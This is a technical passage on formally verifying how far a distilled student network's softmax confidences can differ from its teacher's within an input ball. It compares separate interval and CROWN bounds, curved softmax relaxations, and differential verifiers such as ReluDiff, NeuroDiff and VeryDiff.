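z₁ is exactly 2 larger than z₂ for every x, so the first class's confidence is always 0.88. The separate ranges, [1, 3] for z₁ and [−1, 1] for z₂, allow z₂ − z₁ to be anywhere from −4 to 0, which gives a confidence range of 0.50 to 0.98. No x reaches the lower end, because it needs both z₁ = 1, which requires x = −1, and z₂ = 1, which requires x = 1.

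Bounding the difference directly as a network output fixes this, using the row subtraction that Zhang and colleagues note for CROWN. Here the two rows are the same and the constants differ by 2, so the x terms cancel before any bounding starts. The difference is exactly −2, and the confidence range shrinks to the single value 0.88.

Ten classes form 45 pairs, and each pair needs an upper and a lower bound, so a network needs 90 bounds instead of 20. The ranges of the hidden units are the same for all of them, so most of the computation in CROWN doesn't grow. With 100 classes there are 4,950 pairs, and the extra computation starts to matter.

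Lamb and colleagues define the difference ranges over the box of logits, so their bound as printed has this loss for both networks. The solver they use could avoid it by maximising zⱼ − zᵢ directly, under the constraints it already uses for single logits.

With two classes, an exact range for the one difference gives an exact range for the confidence. With three or more this need not hold, because different rivals may come closest to class i at different inputs. Suppose x again lies between −1 and 1 and the logits are

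z₁ = 0, z₂ = x, z₃ = −x

Both z₂ − z₁ and z₃ − z₁ have the exact range [−1, 1], and these ranges alone bound the confidence of class 1 between 0.155 and 0.576. But the two differences always have opposite values, x and −x, so the true confidence is 1/(1 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ), which ranges only from 0.245 at x = ±1 to 0.333 at x = 0. A tighter bound must account for how the differences vary together.

### Bounds that an optimiser can use

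One way to keep track is to give the whole problem to an optimiser, with the input, the hidden units, the logits and the confidence p all as variables. The triangle relaxation already covers the ReLUs. The softmax needs a constraint that links p to the logits. Its exact equation is a poor choice because the softmax is neither convex nor concave, so a hill-climbing solver can stop at a local maximum, just as an attack can. With two classes, for example, the softmax is an S-shaped curve that is convex below a confidence of 0.5 and concave above it.

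Wei and colleagues solve this by bounding p from below with a convex function of the logits and from above with a concave one. The allowed combinations of logits and confidence then form a convex set. Any local maximum of a linear or concave objective over this set is also a global maximum.

To write their bounds compactly, let dⱼ = zⱼ − zᵢ and S = 1 + Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(dⱼ), so that p = 1/S. Let p₋ and p₊ be the constant lower and upper bounds from the difference ranges. The first pair of bounds treats softmax as a sum of exponentials followed by a reciprocal, and Wei and colleagues call it ER:

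- lower: p ≥ 1/S̄, where S̄ replaces each exp(dⱼ) in S by the straight line joining its values at aⱼ and bⱼ
- upper: p ≤ p₊ + p₋ − p₊·p₋·S

The lower bound is sound because an exponential lies below the line joining two of its points, between those points, so S̄ is at least S. The upper bound relies on the curve 1/S also lying below the line joining its ends, at S = 1/p₊ and S = 1/p₋. That line is p₊ + p₋ − p₊·p₋·S.

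Their second construction takes logarithms first. Since log p = −log S, and the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, log p is a concave function of the logits. Replacing the final exponential by a line then gives the log-sum-exp (LSE) upper bound:

p ≤ (1 − w)·p₊ + w·p₋, where w = (log S + log p₊) / (log p₊ − log p₋)

The weight w goes from 0 when S is smallest to 1 when S is largest. The ER upper bound is also a weighted average of p₊ and p₋, but its weight is linear in S instead of log S. A logarithm rises fastest at the start of its range, so the LSE bound moves towards p₋ sooner as S grows and is never looser than the ER bound.

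For two classes, the LSE lower bound is a weighted geometric mean of p₋ and p₊, and the ER lower bound is a harmonic mean with the same weights, so the LSE bound is at least as tight. For more classes, Wei and colleagues give two LSE lower bounds. One is exp(zᵢ) divided by a sum in which lines replace the exponentials of the logits themselves. The other, marked with a star, first subtracts the logit of the class with the highest midpoint. Neither is always tighter than the ER bound.

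Before their work, verifiers of transformers (networks that use softmax internally, to weight parts of their input) replaced the exponentials by lines and then the reciprocal by another line. Applied to the three-class example, with d₂ = x and d₃ = −x, the methods give these limits on the confidence in class 1 after optimising over x:

| Bound | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, from difference ranges | 0.155 | 0.576 |
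| Linear at each step | 0.227 | 0.689 |
| ER | 0.245 | 0.463 |
| LSE | 0.245 | 0.400 |
| True range | 0.245 | 0.333 |

The ER upper bound here is 0.731 − 0.0895·(1 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ). Since eˣ + e⁻ˣ is at least 2, the bound is at most 0.463. The formula keeps x, so it excludes the impossible case in which both rivals are at their lowest.

The stepwise linear method gives a looser upper bound than the constant method. Its linear lower bounds on the two exponentials reach 0 at dⱼ = −1, so it can guarantee only S ≥ 1 in advance, although the true minimum is 3. The linear upper bound on 1/S must then start at S = 1, where 1/S is 1, which loosens the final bound when the two steps are combined.

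CROWN needs linear bounds, so it can't use these curved ones directly. A convex function lies above all its tangent planes and a concave one lies below them, so any tangent plane to an ER or LSE bound is a sound linear bound. Wei and colleagues take the tangent at the midpoint of the logit ranges. In the three-class example, the tangent to the LSE upper bound gives 0.400 again, because the x terms cancel. Linearising once at the end loosens the bound much less in this example than linearising at every step.

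### How tight these bounds are in practice

Wei and colleagues tested the bounds on random confidence vectors, converting them into logits and letting each logit move by up to 1 either way. With 16 classes, the stepwise linear upper bound for a low-confidence class was on average at least ten times as far from the true value as the constant bound, and with 128 classes more than a hundred times as far. The excess gap of the LSE upper bound was consistently about half that of the ER upper bound. When the logits could move by only 0.2, even the stepwise linear bound was tighter than the constant one.

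The improvement in the lower bounds depended on the class's confidence. On low-confidence classes, the better LSE version had a gap at least 2.5 times smaller than ER's. On classes with a confidence of about 0.9 or more, the starred version coincides with ER and gave no gain. The top class of a trained classifier usually has confidence this high, so a certificate for its lowest confidence would benefit least.

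Their experiment with ensembles is closer to the teacher-student case, because it bounds the output confidences of several networks on the same altered image. They trained five networks on MNIST, averaged their confidences, and computed an upper bound on the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct class, using triangle relaxations of the ReLUs. At a radius of 4/256, the average over 100 images was 0.726 with the linear bounds and 0.690 with LSE, compared with 0.105 on unaltered images. These averages certify a geometric mean confidence of at least 0.48 and 0.50 respectively, compared with 0.90 on unaltered images.

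That is a small gain for the extra computation. The time per image rose from 11 to 92 seconds, though Wei and colleagues used a general-purpose solver not adapted to the problem. All versions included the constant bounds as constraints, so the comparison does not show how much an optimiser gains over constant bounds alone. On CIFAR-10 the curved bounds again helped somewhat, and ER did better than LSE.

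The differences were larger in transformers. On a medium-sized attention network for MNIST at a radius of 5/256, CROWN certified 30.0% of test images with the stepwise linear bounds and 71.6% with tangents to the starred LSE bound. Softmax is in the middle of these networks, where later layers can amplify any looseness in its bounds. A distilled classifier applies softmax last, so better softmax bounds would probably improve bounds on the confidence gap by less than these results suggest.

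### The limit of what a box can give

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) proves that no method that uses only the logit ranges can improve on the exact optimum over the box. The result covers any weighted sum of confidences, c₁p₁ + … + c_K p_K. Setting the weight of class i to 1 and all other weights to 0 recovers the bounds that Lamb and colleagues use.

The proof changes one logit at a time and holds the others fixed. If y is the exponential of that logit, the weighted sum has the form (cy + A)/(y + D), where c is the weight of that class and A and D are constants. Its slope has the sign of cD − A, which does not depend on y, so moving the logit to one end of its range never makes the result worse. Some corner of the box is therefore optimal.

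For K classes the box has up to 2ᴷ corners, but only K + 1 need checking. The minimum of the sum can be found by sorting the classes by weight, setting the logits of the first m classes to their upper ends and the rest to their lower ends, and trying every m from 0 to K. With ten classes, this means checking 11 candidates instead of 1,024. The general result is useful when someone acts on a combined confidence, such as the total for several diagnoses with the same treatment. With four classes and every logit between −1 and 1, the combined confidence of two classes is at most 0.881, whereas adding their separate upper bounds gives 1.42.

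Rezazadeh and Davoodi compared their exact solution with the LSE bounds on random attention problems of 4 to 128 scores (the inputs to the softmax). With the exact solution, the distance between the certified bound and the best attack was 13 to 20 percent smaller, and the computation took between a third and a twenty-fourth of the time. But their theorem already guarantees that the LSE bounds cannot be tighter than the exact solution when only the box is known. The LSE bounds have the advantage of remaining functions of the logits, so an optimiser can combine them with information about how the logits vary together.

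Correlations also matter in their other experiments. On several small attention blocks, the box method matched or beat α-CROWN while running 30 to 100 times faster. But α-CROWN certified more on a block with a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output.

### Splitting the curved functions

Branch and bound can also tighten softmax bounds. If we split the three-class example at x = 0, the differences on the right half have the ranges [0, 1] and [−1, 0]. The constant upper bound falls from 0.576 to 0.422, and the left half gives the same bound by symmetry. Four equal pieces give 0.384 and eight give 0.360, approaching the true maximum of 0.333. An image has too many pixels to divide the ball this way, so verifiers split the ranges of numbers inside the network instead.

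*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends the splitting in α,β-CROWN to functions other than ReLU, including the exponentials and divisions in a softmax. Unlike a ReLU, an exponential stays curved on both sides of any split, so the best split point is not obvious. The paper's method, GenBaB, searches beforehand for the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower linear bounds on the two sides, and stores the results in a table. To choose which neuron to split, it uses linear bounds saved from the first pass to estimate how much each candidate split would help.

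They tested GenBaB on four small vision transformers for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1/255. They removed images that plain CROWN could verify and images on which an attack succeeded, which left 300 problems across the four networks. α,β-CROWN verified 22 of these without splitting and 242 with GenBaB. Splitting only the ReLUs verified 235, so splitting the other functions as well added only 7.

This is only indirect evidence about output confidences, because the property was that the label does not change and the softmaxes were again inside the network. Still, it suggests splitting the ReLUs first to get tighter confidence ranges for a ReLU classifier. Splitting them narrows the logit differences, and the constant softmax bounds then give narrower confidence ranges without further changes. Shi and colleagues also report that GenBaB outperformed Wei and colleagues' method on the latter's own attention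 networks.

### Saturation and temperature

The effect of a loose logit range depends on where the range lies. With two classes, a small change in z₂ − z₁ changes the confidence p by about p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.01 at p = 0.99. A general constant for softmax, such as Nair's, must allow for the steepest case, whereas the logit-difference bounds follow the actual curve.

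Saturation keeps a certificate tight only while the leading class stays well ahead throughout the computed range. Suppose the lead is 5 at the center of the ball and the bounds allow it to change by up to r in either direction. The lowest certified confidence is 0.95 at r = 2, 0.73 at r = 4, 0.12 at r = 7 and 0.02 at r = 9. A modest increase in r can therefore turn an informative confidence range into an almost vacuous one.

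The bound gets looser as the number of classes grows, because it assumes that all the other classes come as close as they can to the leading class on the same altered image. If each of nine other classes can come within 2 logits of the leading class, the lower bound on the leading class's confidence is 0.45. With only one other class at that distance, its confidence would be 0.88.

Temperature moves the ranges along the same curve, because it divides every aⱼ and bⱼ by T. This needs no new pass through the network. A higher temperature narrows some confidence ranges and widens others:

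| Range of z₂ − z₁ | Confidence in class 1, T = 1 | Confidence in class 1, T = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0.269 to 0.731 | 0.438 to 0.562 |
| [−4, 0] | 0.500 to 0.982 | 0.500 to 0.731 |
| [−6, −4] | 0.982 to 0.998 | 0.731 to 0.818 |

In the last row, the confidence range grows from 0.016 to 0.087 because the higher temperature moves the logits out of the flat part of the curve.

On MNIST, Lamb and colleagues trained the conventionally distilled student at temperature 4 and the adversarially distilled ones at temperature 2, but their confidence gap uses the ordinary softmax, at temperature 1. A small gap during training can therefore become larger in use. With the same weights, the example pair has a gap of 0.012 at temperature 4 and 0.023 at temperature 1. As the temperature rises, every confidence approaches 1/C, where C is the number of classes, so the gap between any two networks approaches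 zero. A certificate should use the temperature at which each network will run, including any rescaling of the student's logits that engineers apply after training to improve its calibration.

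## Subtracting the two networks' bounds, and why this overstates the gap

Each network now has a confidence range for every class, but nothing so far compares the two networks. Lamb and colleagues do this by subtraction. For a given class, let [L_t, U_t] be the teacher's range and [L_s, U_s] the student's. The teacher's confidence can exceed the student's by at most U_t − L_s, and the student's can exceed the teacher's by at most U_s − L_t. The certified bound is the largest of these numbers over all classes:

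certified bound = max over classes of max(U_t − L_s, U_s − L_t)

This bound is sound. For any input x in the ball and any class, the teacher's confidence is at most U_t and the student's is at least L_s, so teacher minus student is at most U_t − L_s. Likewise, student minus teacher is at most U_s − L_t. The absolute difference equals one of these two differences, so it cannot exceed the larger of their bounds. This holds for every x and every class, so it also holds for δ*. The proof works with any method of finding the ranges, as long as the ranges are sound.

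The formula in the 2023 paper also takes absolute values, but this doesn't change the maximum. A difference is negative only when the ranges don't overlap, and the other difference is then at least as large as its absolute value. For example, if the teacher's range is [0.2, 0.3] and the student's is [0.6, 0.8], then U_t − L_s is −0.3, whose absolute value is 0.3, but U_s − L_t is 0.6.

### Extremes at different inputs

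In the example pair, the teacher's confidence in the first class ranges from 0.731 to 0.881 and the student's from 0.731 to 0.858. Subtracting the student's minimum from the teacher's maximum gives 0.150, and subtracting the teacher's minimum from the student's maximum gives 0.127. The second class gives the same two numbers in reverse order, so the certified bound is 0.150. The true gap is 0.023, less than a sixth of that. With the wider logit ranges from interval arithmetic, the bound would be 0.222.

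The teacher reaches 0.881 at x = ±1, but the student falls to 0.731 only at x = 0. The bound therefore compares the two networks at different inputs, whereas δ* compares them at the same input. All four ends of these ranges are exact, so relaxation does not cause the overstatement.

*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) gives an example without ReLUs. For x between −1 and 1, the functions 2.1x and 2x never differ by more than 0.1. Their exact ranges are [−2.1, 2.1] and [−2, 2], and subtracting these ranges gives a bound of 4.1 on the difference.

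### An exact copy of the teacher

If the student is an exact copy of the teacher, the true gap is 0 for every ball. But in the example, both networks have the confidence range 0.731 to 0.881, so the certified bound is 0.150. In general, the bound for a copy is the width of the teacher's widest confidence range.

Paulsen and colleagues tested existing verifiers on identical networks. They merged a network and its copy into one larger network that receives a single input and outputs the difference, which is always 0. Sharing the input gave the verifiers a better chance than plain subtraction would. Even so, ReluVal timed out after several hours without proving that the difference was small, and DeepPoly could not have proved it in any amount of time. They failed because the approximations at the ReLUs did not preserve the information that both halves were computing the same thing.

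Certifying the teacher against itself is a useful check on any certificate of this kind and needs no new computation. If a student's bound is close to the teacher's bound against itself, most of the student's bound may come from the subtraction rather than from a difference between the networks.

### The width floor

The copy is the extreme case of a general limit. For any class, add the two differences:

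(U_t − L_s) + (U_s − L_t) = (U_t − L_t) + (U_s − L_s)

The right-hand side is the sum of the widths of the two confidence ranges. The larger of two numbers is at least their average, so the certified bound is at least the average of the two widths. The bound exceeds that average by the distance between the midpoints of the ranges. In the example pair, the widths are 0.150 and 0.127, and their average is more than nine tenths of the bound.

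A better verifier can shrink the computed ranges, but only down to the true ones. Once the ranges are exact, as they are here, the floor depends on how much each network's confidence varies over the ball. Lamb and colleagues found their bounds loose at larger radii and called for a more sophisticated method. Tighter relaxations would reduce some of this looseness, but the error from subtraction would remain even if a perfect verifier were run on each network separately.

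Loose ranges raise the minimum bound further. In the earlier example of a lead of 5 logits that may change by up to 7, the computed confidence ranges from 0.12 to almost 1, so the certified bound on the gap between that network and an exact copy is 0.88.

An experiment in *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) shows this floor, using copies of a network that store numbers with fewer bits. An 8-bit copy should be much closer to the original than a 4-bit one. They bounded the original and each copy separately, then subtracted to get an interval for the difference in the predicted class's logit. For an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the average width of this interval was 7.02 for the 4-bit copy and 7.95 for the 8-bit copy. When they bounded the difference directly, the average width was 3.14 for the 4-bit copy and 1.02 for the 8-bit copy. Part of the excess from subtraction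 comes from the plain interval arithmetic they used for the copies. But the width after subtraction is always the sum of the two separate widths, so a closer copy does not necessarily get a narrower interval. For a network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, subtraction gave a width of 226 at 8 bits.

### Two easy repairs

The floor applies to one undivided ball. If we cut the ball into pieces, bound both networks on each piece and keep the largest difference, the widths and the floor both shrink. Cutting the example interval at x = 0 does not help, because each half still contains both extremes. Cutting it into four equal pieces lowers the bound from 0.150 to 0.087, and finer cuts bring it as close to 0.023 as we like.

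This works in one dimension but quickly takes too much computation as the number of inputs grows. Paulsen and colleagues ran ReluVal, which refines its bounds by cutting up the input region, on 42 problems from aircraft collision avoidance. The networks had only five inputs each, compared with 784 for an MNIST network, yet the tool had to check more than 66 million pieces.

We could also subtract the linear functions of x that CROWN uses to bound each logit, and take the extremes afterwards. The parts that depend on x can then cancel, but the constants that allow for relaxation error add up. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small network and a copy with its weights rounded to whole numbers. Subtracting the linear functions bounds the output difference between −21.83 and 21.12, and the constants alone account for 14.73 of the 21.83. The paper's own method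 proves that the difference lies between −1.65 and 1.18. In this report's example pair, early subtraction changes nothing, because CROWN's linear functions are already constants.

### A low bound can reward the wrong student

The floor depends on how much the student's confidence varies, so making it vary less can lower the student's bound, even if the teacher's confidence varies. The table compares four students with the example teacher, whose first logit is 1 + |x|. The second logit is 0 throughout.

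| Student's first logit | Student's confidence range | True gap | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + \|x\| (exact copy) | 0.731 to 0.881 | 0 | 0.150 |
| 1 + 0.8\|x\| (example student) | 0.731 to 0.858 | 0.023 | 0.150 |
| 1.8 − 0.8\|x\| | 0.731 to 0.858 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 1.424 (constant) | 0.806 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

The constant student ignores its input, yet its certified bound is half that of the exact copy. The bound is correct, since the student's confidence never differs from the teacher's by more than 0.075. But selecting the student with the lowest certified bound would favor this one over a perfect imitation. No student can get a lower bound with this teacher, because the floor is never less than half the teacher's width.

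An attack would expose the problem here because it would find almost no gap for the copy and a gap of 0.075 for the constant student. Lamb and colleagues recommend reading the two kinds of bound together. That seems especially important when comparing training methods, since a method might lower the certified bound by making students less sensitive to their inputs rather than more faithful to the teacher.

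The student with first logit 1.8 − 0.8|x| has the same confidence range as the example student, but it becomes less confident exactly where the teacher becomes more confident, and its true gap is 0.150. A formula that used only the ranges would return the same number for both students, so any number below 0.150 would be too low for this one. Subtraction therefore gives the tightest bound possible from the ranges alone. Improving on it requires information about how the two networks behave on the same input.

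In that sense, the certificate adds no information to the two single-network certificates. One team could bound the teacher and another the student without seeing each other's network, and anyone could then compute the certified bound from their two lists of numbers. Banerjee and Singh (2024) describe the same weakness more generally in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, where they note that verification tools built to analyse a single run of a network give imprecise results for properties that link several runs.

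### What separate bounding does well

Bounding the two networks independently also allows the teacher and student to have any architecture, and each can have its own verifier. Methods that track the difference layer by layer are more restrictive. Teuber and colleagues' method can pad a narrow layer with zeros to match a wider one, but it needs networks of equal depth, which rules out Lamb and colleagues' MNIST pairs. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) notes that such methods give tighter bounds when the networks share an architecture and have similar weights. A smaller student trained from scratch usually differs from its teacher in both architecture and weights.

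Bounding the networks separately also saves computation when there are several candidate students. Lamb and colleagues distilled four students from each teacher. For a given image and radius, a verifier has to compute the teacher's ranges only once, so comparing all four students with the teacher takes five runs. A method that analyses each student-teacher pair together has to include the teacher four times.

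Exact verification benefits even more from handling the networks separately. For the MNIST networks, the worst case is 2¹⁵⁰ combinations of ReLU states for the teacher and 2⁸⁰ for a student, compared with 2²³⁰ for the pair. In practice, solvers check far fewer combinations, but two smaller problems are still likely to be easier than one large one.

The bound is tight when both networks are nearly constant in the ball. If the ranges are exact, only one network needs to be nearly constant. At the input where the teacher's confidence reaches U_t, the student's is at most U_s, so the true gap is at least U_t − U_s. The difference U_t − L_s exceeds this by the width of the student's range, so it overstates the true gap by at most that width. The same argument at the input where the student reaches L_s shows that the excess is also at most the width of the teacher's range. The other direction works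 the same way, so the bound overstates the gap by at most the smaller of the two widths for the class that sets the bound.

Confident networks often have narrow confidence ranges over a small ball. Suppose the teacher's exact range for the top class is 0.980 to 0.995 and the student's is 0.970 to 0.990. Subtraction gives a bound of 0.025 for that class, and the true gap is at least 0.010. A user who acts on a confidence threshold of 0.9 would not need a tighter bound. The ranges also prove that the two networks assign the same label throughout the ball, because both have confidence above one half in that class. The example pair's ranges prove this too, although subtracting them overstates the pair's confidence gap more than sixfold.

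## Bounding the difference between the two networks directly

A bound can go below the width floor only if it uses the fact that both networks receive the same input. The simplest way is to merge the teacher and the student into one network. Its input x feeds two branches, one with the teacher's weights and one with the student's, and a final linear layer subtracts the student's logits from the teacher's. If one branch has fewer layers, extra layers that copy their input can bring it to the same depth, since ReLU leaves nonnegative numbers unchanged. Any verifier for single networks can then bound the vector of logit differences.

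### A shared input is not enough

In the example pair, the logit difference is 0.2|x|, which is at most 0.2. Suppose a linear program bounds it with a separate triangle for each of the four ReLUs. At x = 0, the triangles let both of the teacher's ReLUs output 0.5 and both of the student's output 0. The teacher's first logit is then 2 and the student's is 1, so the program's upper bound on the difference is 1. Its upper bound on the student's logit minus the teacher's is 0.8. Subtracting the separate ranges [1, 2] and [1, 1.8] gives the same two bounds, so sharing the input between the networks does not tighten them.

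The two networks' first ReLUs both receive x, so their outputs are always equal. The second ReLUs both receive −x, so their outputs are always equal too. The triangles don't enforce these equalities. Each triangle allows a range of outputs for a given x, and the program's solution has the teacher's outputs at the top of the range and the student's at the bottom.

A MILP recovers the true value of 0.2 because it forces each ReLU to be on or off. For positive x, both networks' first ReLUs then output x and their second ReLUs output 0. Splitting the interval at x = 0 also works, because every ReLU is stable on each half and the difference is exactly 0.2x or −0.2x. The same split did not tighten the bounds when the networks were bounded separately. Sharing the input helps a great deal once each ReLU is fixed as on or off, but with hundreds of unstable ReLUs across two branches, fixing them takes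 most of the computation.

Paulsen and colleagues give a slightly larger example, comparing a network with two inputs and four hidden ReLUs to a copy with its weights rounded to whole numbers. Subtracting the two output ranges puts the difference between −25.76 and 22.93. Bounding the output of the joined network narrows this only slightly, to between −21.36 and 19.13. Their tool, ReluDiff, proves in one pass that the difference is between −0.53 and 6.81.

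### Carrying the difference through the layers

Differential verification methods, such as ReluDiff, pair each neuron of one network with a neuron of the other and bound the difference between the two, in addition to computing the usual bounds on each network. The difference is exactly 0 at the input because both networks receive the same x.

At a linear layer, let h_t and h_s be the outputs of a pair of neurons in the previous layer, and w_t and w_s the weights that multiply them. Adding and subtracting w_t·h_s gives

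w_t·h_t − w_s·h_s = w_t·(h_t − h_s) + (w_t − w_s)·h_s

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the difference that this layer's weights create. If the student is an exact copy of the teacher, both terms are 0 in every layer, so the certified difference is 0, which ReluDiff proves in less than a second.

At a ReLU, call the student's input n and the teacher's input n + Δ. The new difference is

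ReLU(n + Δ) − ReLU(n)

Since ReLU never decreases and never rises faster than its input, this number always lies between 0 and Δ. How far the two outputs can drift apart therefore depends on Δ, however widely n itself ranges. Each of the two ReLUs can be off, on or unstable, which makes nine combinations:

| States of the two ReLUs | Difference after the ReLUs |
|---|---|
| Both off | 0 |
| Both on | Δ, unchanged |
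| One on, one off | The input of the one that is on, with the appropriate sign |
| One unstable, one off | The relaxed output of the unstable one, with the appropriate sign |
| One unstable, one on | Needs a new approximation |
| Both unstable | Needs a new approximation |

When both are unstable, ReluDiff bounds the difference by constants. Paulsen and Wang replaced the constants with linear functions in their later tool, NeuroDiff. If Δ ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, these are

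- upper: u(Δ − l)/(u − l)
- lower: −l(Δ − u)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u), like the upper side of the triangle for a single ReLU. Its largest error is again −lu/(u − l), but l and u are now the limits of Δ. In Paulsen and Wang's example of a network and its rounded copy, a neuron receives 1.9x₁ − 1.9x₂ in the original and 2x₁ − 2x₂ in the copy, with both inputs between −2 and 2. The original neuron's input ranges from −7.6 to 7.6, so the triangle relaxation has an error of up to 3.8. The difference Δ ranges only from −0.4 to 0.4, so its upper line has an error of at most 0.2.

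These small errors still grow over several layers. NeuroDiff reduces the growth by assigning new symbols to some of the differences at unstable neurons. Later layers can then cancel a symbol where it occurs with opposite signs. For the full network in the example, ReluDiff bounds the output difference between −3.11 and 2.56. The linear functions narrow this to between −1.97 and 1.42, and the extra symbols narrow it to between −1.65 and 1.18. Each symbol enlarges the matrices that NeuroDiff must multiply, so it limits their number and gives priority to the earliest layers, where an error can grow the most.

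VeryDiff, a tool by Teuber and colleagues, builds this kind of cancellation into its representation, which is called a zonotope. It writes every quantity as a constant plus multiples of the inputs and of error terms, each of which can be anything from −1 to 1. An unstable ReLU adds one error term. The bounds on the teacher, the student and their difference all use the same terms, so an error that affects two quantities in the same way can cancel when the tool subtracts one from the other.

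### The example pair again

The first layers of the example networks are identical, so Δ is 0 at both hidden neurons and stays 0 after the ReLUs. The whole difference arises in the last layer, where the teacher has weights of 1 and the student has weights of 0.8. If h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the two hidden neurons, the logit difference is

0.2·h₁ + 0.2·h₂

ReluDiff knows only that each output lies between 0 and 1, which gives a bound of 0.4. NeuroDiff uses the linear upper bounds (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2. These add up to 1, so its bound is 0.2, the true maximum. VeryDiff writes the outputs as

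h₁ = 0.25 + 0.5x + 0.25e₁ and h₂ = 0.25 − 0.5x + 0.25e₂

with error terms e₁ and e₂. The x terms cancel in the sum, which therefore lies between 0 and 1, and the bound is again 0.2.

The result also holds when the first layers differ. The student's function stays the same if the factor of 0.8 is moved into its first layer, so that its hidden neurons are ReLU(0.8x) and ReLU(−0.8x). The differences before the ReLUs are then 0.2x and −0.2x. NeuroDiff's upper lines for the differences after the ReLUs are 0.1x + 0.1 and −0.1x + 0.1, which also add up to 0.2.

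### From logit differences to confidence differences

All these tools bound differences between raw outputs. To turn such a bound into a limit on the confidence gap, consider how fast the confidence pᵢ in class i changes when the logits change. It changes at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) when its own logit rises, and at the rate −pᵢpⱼ when the logit of another class j rises. If no logit moves faster than 1, then pᵢ changes fastest when its own logit rises and all the others fall. The other confidences add up to 1 − pᵢ, so the total rate is

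pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ pᵢpⱼ = 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

This is at most ½, at pᵢ = ½. Moving in a straight line from the student's logits b to the teacher's logits a therefore changes no confidence by more than half the largest logit difference:

‖softmax(a) − softmax(b)‖∞ ≤ ½‖a − b‖∞

This is the ℓ∞ case of a result that Nair proves for every p-norm. The other cases follow because the matrix of rates is symmetric, so its rows and columns have the same absolute sums, and a standard inequality bounds every p-norm of a matrix by its largest absolute row and column sums. The constant cannot be smaller, because with C classes and logits (ln(C − 1), 0, …, 0), the first confidence is ½ and the rate reaches its maximum. At temperature T, the constant becomes 1/(2T).

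For the example pair, the logit difference is 0.2, so the inequality bounds the confidence gap by 0.1. We can tighten this bound because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. The logits of the two networks differ by (0.2, 0) at x = ±1. Adding 0.1 to both of the student's logits changes the difference to (0.1, −0.1), which lowers the bound to 0.05. In general, if dᵢ is the difference between the networks' logits for class i, the confidence gap is at most a quarter of the largest value of dᵢ − dⱼ over all pairs of classes.

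The quarter is the largest possible value of p(1 − p), but the two networks' separate confidence ranges often rule it out. Both example networks have a first logit of at least 1, so their confidences are at least 0.731 and p(1 − p) is at most 0.197. Multiplying 0.197 by 0.2 gives 0.039. The same refinement works with more classes, because each confidence is a sigmoid of the log-odds for its class, and the two networks' log-odds differ by at most the largest dᵢ − dⱼ. In every row except the first and last, the table multiplies the bound on the logit difference by 0.197.

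| Method | Bound on the logit difference | Bound on the confidence gap |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounding | 1 | 0.150 |
| Joined network with separate triangles | 1 | 0.197 |
| Difference bounds with constants (ReluDiff) | 0.4 | 0.079 |
| Difference bounds with linear functions (NeuroDiff, VeryDiff) | 0.2 | 0.039 |
| Joined network with a MILP | 0.2 | 0.039 |
| True value | 0.2 | 0.023 |

In the second row, the joined network does worse than plain subtraction of the confidence ranges. Even the bound of 0.039 combines extremes from different inputs, since the logits differ most at x = ±1 and softmax is steepest at x = 0, but this loosens the bound much less than before. Cutting the interval into four equal pieces lowers it to 0.032, while bounding the networks separately on the same pieces gives 0.087. An optimiser could also keep x as a variable all the way to the confidences by using the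 curved softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues, an upper one for the teacher and a lower one for the student. With a single cut at x = 0, this gives a bound of 0.030.

### How much VeryDiff could certify

Teuber and colleagues' tests of VeryDiff provide the best evidence that difference bounds help on real networks. Their main MNIST benchmark compares a classifier with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs to a copy with 5% of its neurons pruned. For each of 701 queries, every tool had two minutes to prove that no output differs by 1 or more between the two networks, either when every pixel can change by 3 to 6 brightness steps or when 15 to 24 chosen pixels can take any value.

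VeryDiff proved 352 of these, while α,β-CROWN proved 175 on the joined network. With its difference bounds switched off and everything else unchanged, VeryDiff proved only 23. This is the most convincing comparison because it isolates the effect of the difference bounds. The comparison with α,β-CROWN is less fair, since Teuber and colleagues ran all the tools on a single processor thread and α,β-CROWN gets much of its speed from GPUs. α,β-CROWN also found more counterexamples than VeryDiff, 110 against 62.

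Difference bounds matter less when the input has few dimensions. VeryDiff proved 150 of 306 queries about aircraft collision avoidance networks, which have five inputs, with difference bounds and 149 without them. Splitting the input region makes most ReLUs in these networks stable, as a single split did in the example pair.

Difference bounds also help after retraining. Teuber and colleagues pruned 21% or 51% of the weights of several MNIST networks and trained the pruned copies further to recover their accuracy. The bounds raised the number of proofs from 106 to 484 out of 3,200 queries. VeryDiff still proved only 15% of them, compared with half on the lightly pruned copy. Larger networks in the second set account for some of that drop.

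Proving that each logit differs by at most 1 limits the confidence gap only to 0.5. In a two-class problem, two networks whose logits each differ by just under 1 could assign the same class confidences of 0.73 and 0.27, and so choose different labels. To certify a gap of 0.05 from the ½ inequality alone, a tool would have to prove a logit tolerance of 0.1, which is much harder. A looser tolerance is enough when the networks are confident, because softmax is flatter there.

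Numerical rounding matters more here than for looser bounds. Teuber and colleagues note that, for all available equivalence verifiers, there is no principled argument that the proofs hold under floating-point arithmetic. They therefore left out the pairs on which Paulsen and Wang had tested NeuroDiff, in which the second network was a copy of the first with its weights reduced from 32 to 16 bits.

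### Agreement wherever the teacher is confident

Difference bounds do not help prove that two classifiers choose the same label, which is a natural requirement for a student and its teacher. On the lightly pruned MNIST networks, VeryDiff proved equal labels for 885 queries with difference bounds and 895 without. Teuber and colleagues explain that the teacher's top class may lead by an arbitrarily small margin. If the difference bound allows the student's margin to be any smaller, that margin could be negative, so the bound cannot rule out a different label. Computing it only takes time away from splitting the input.

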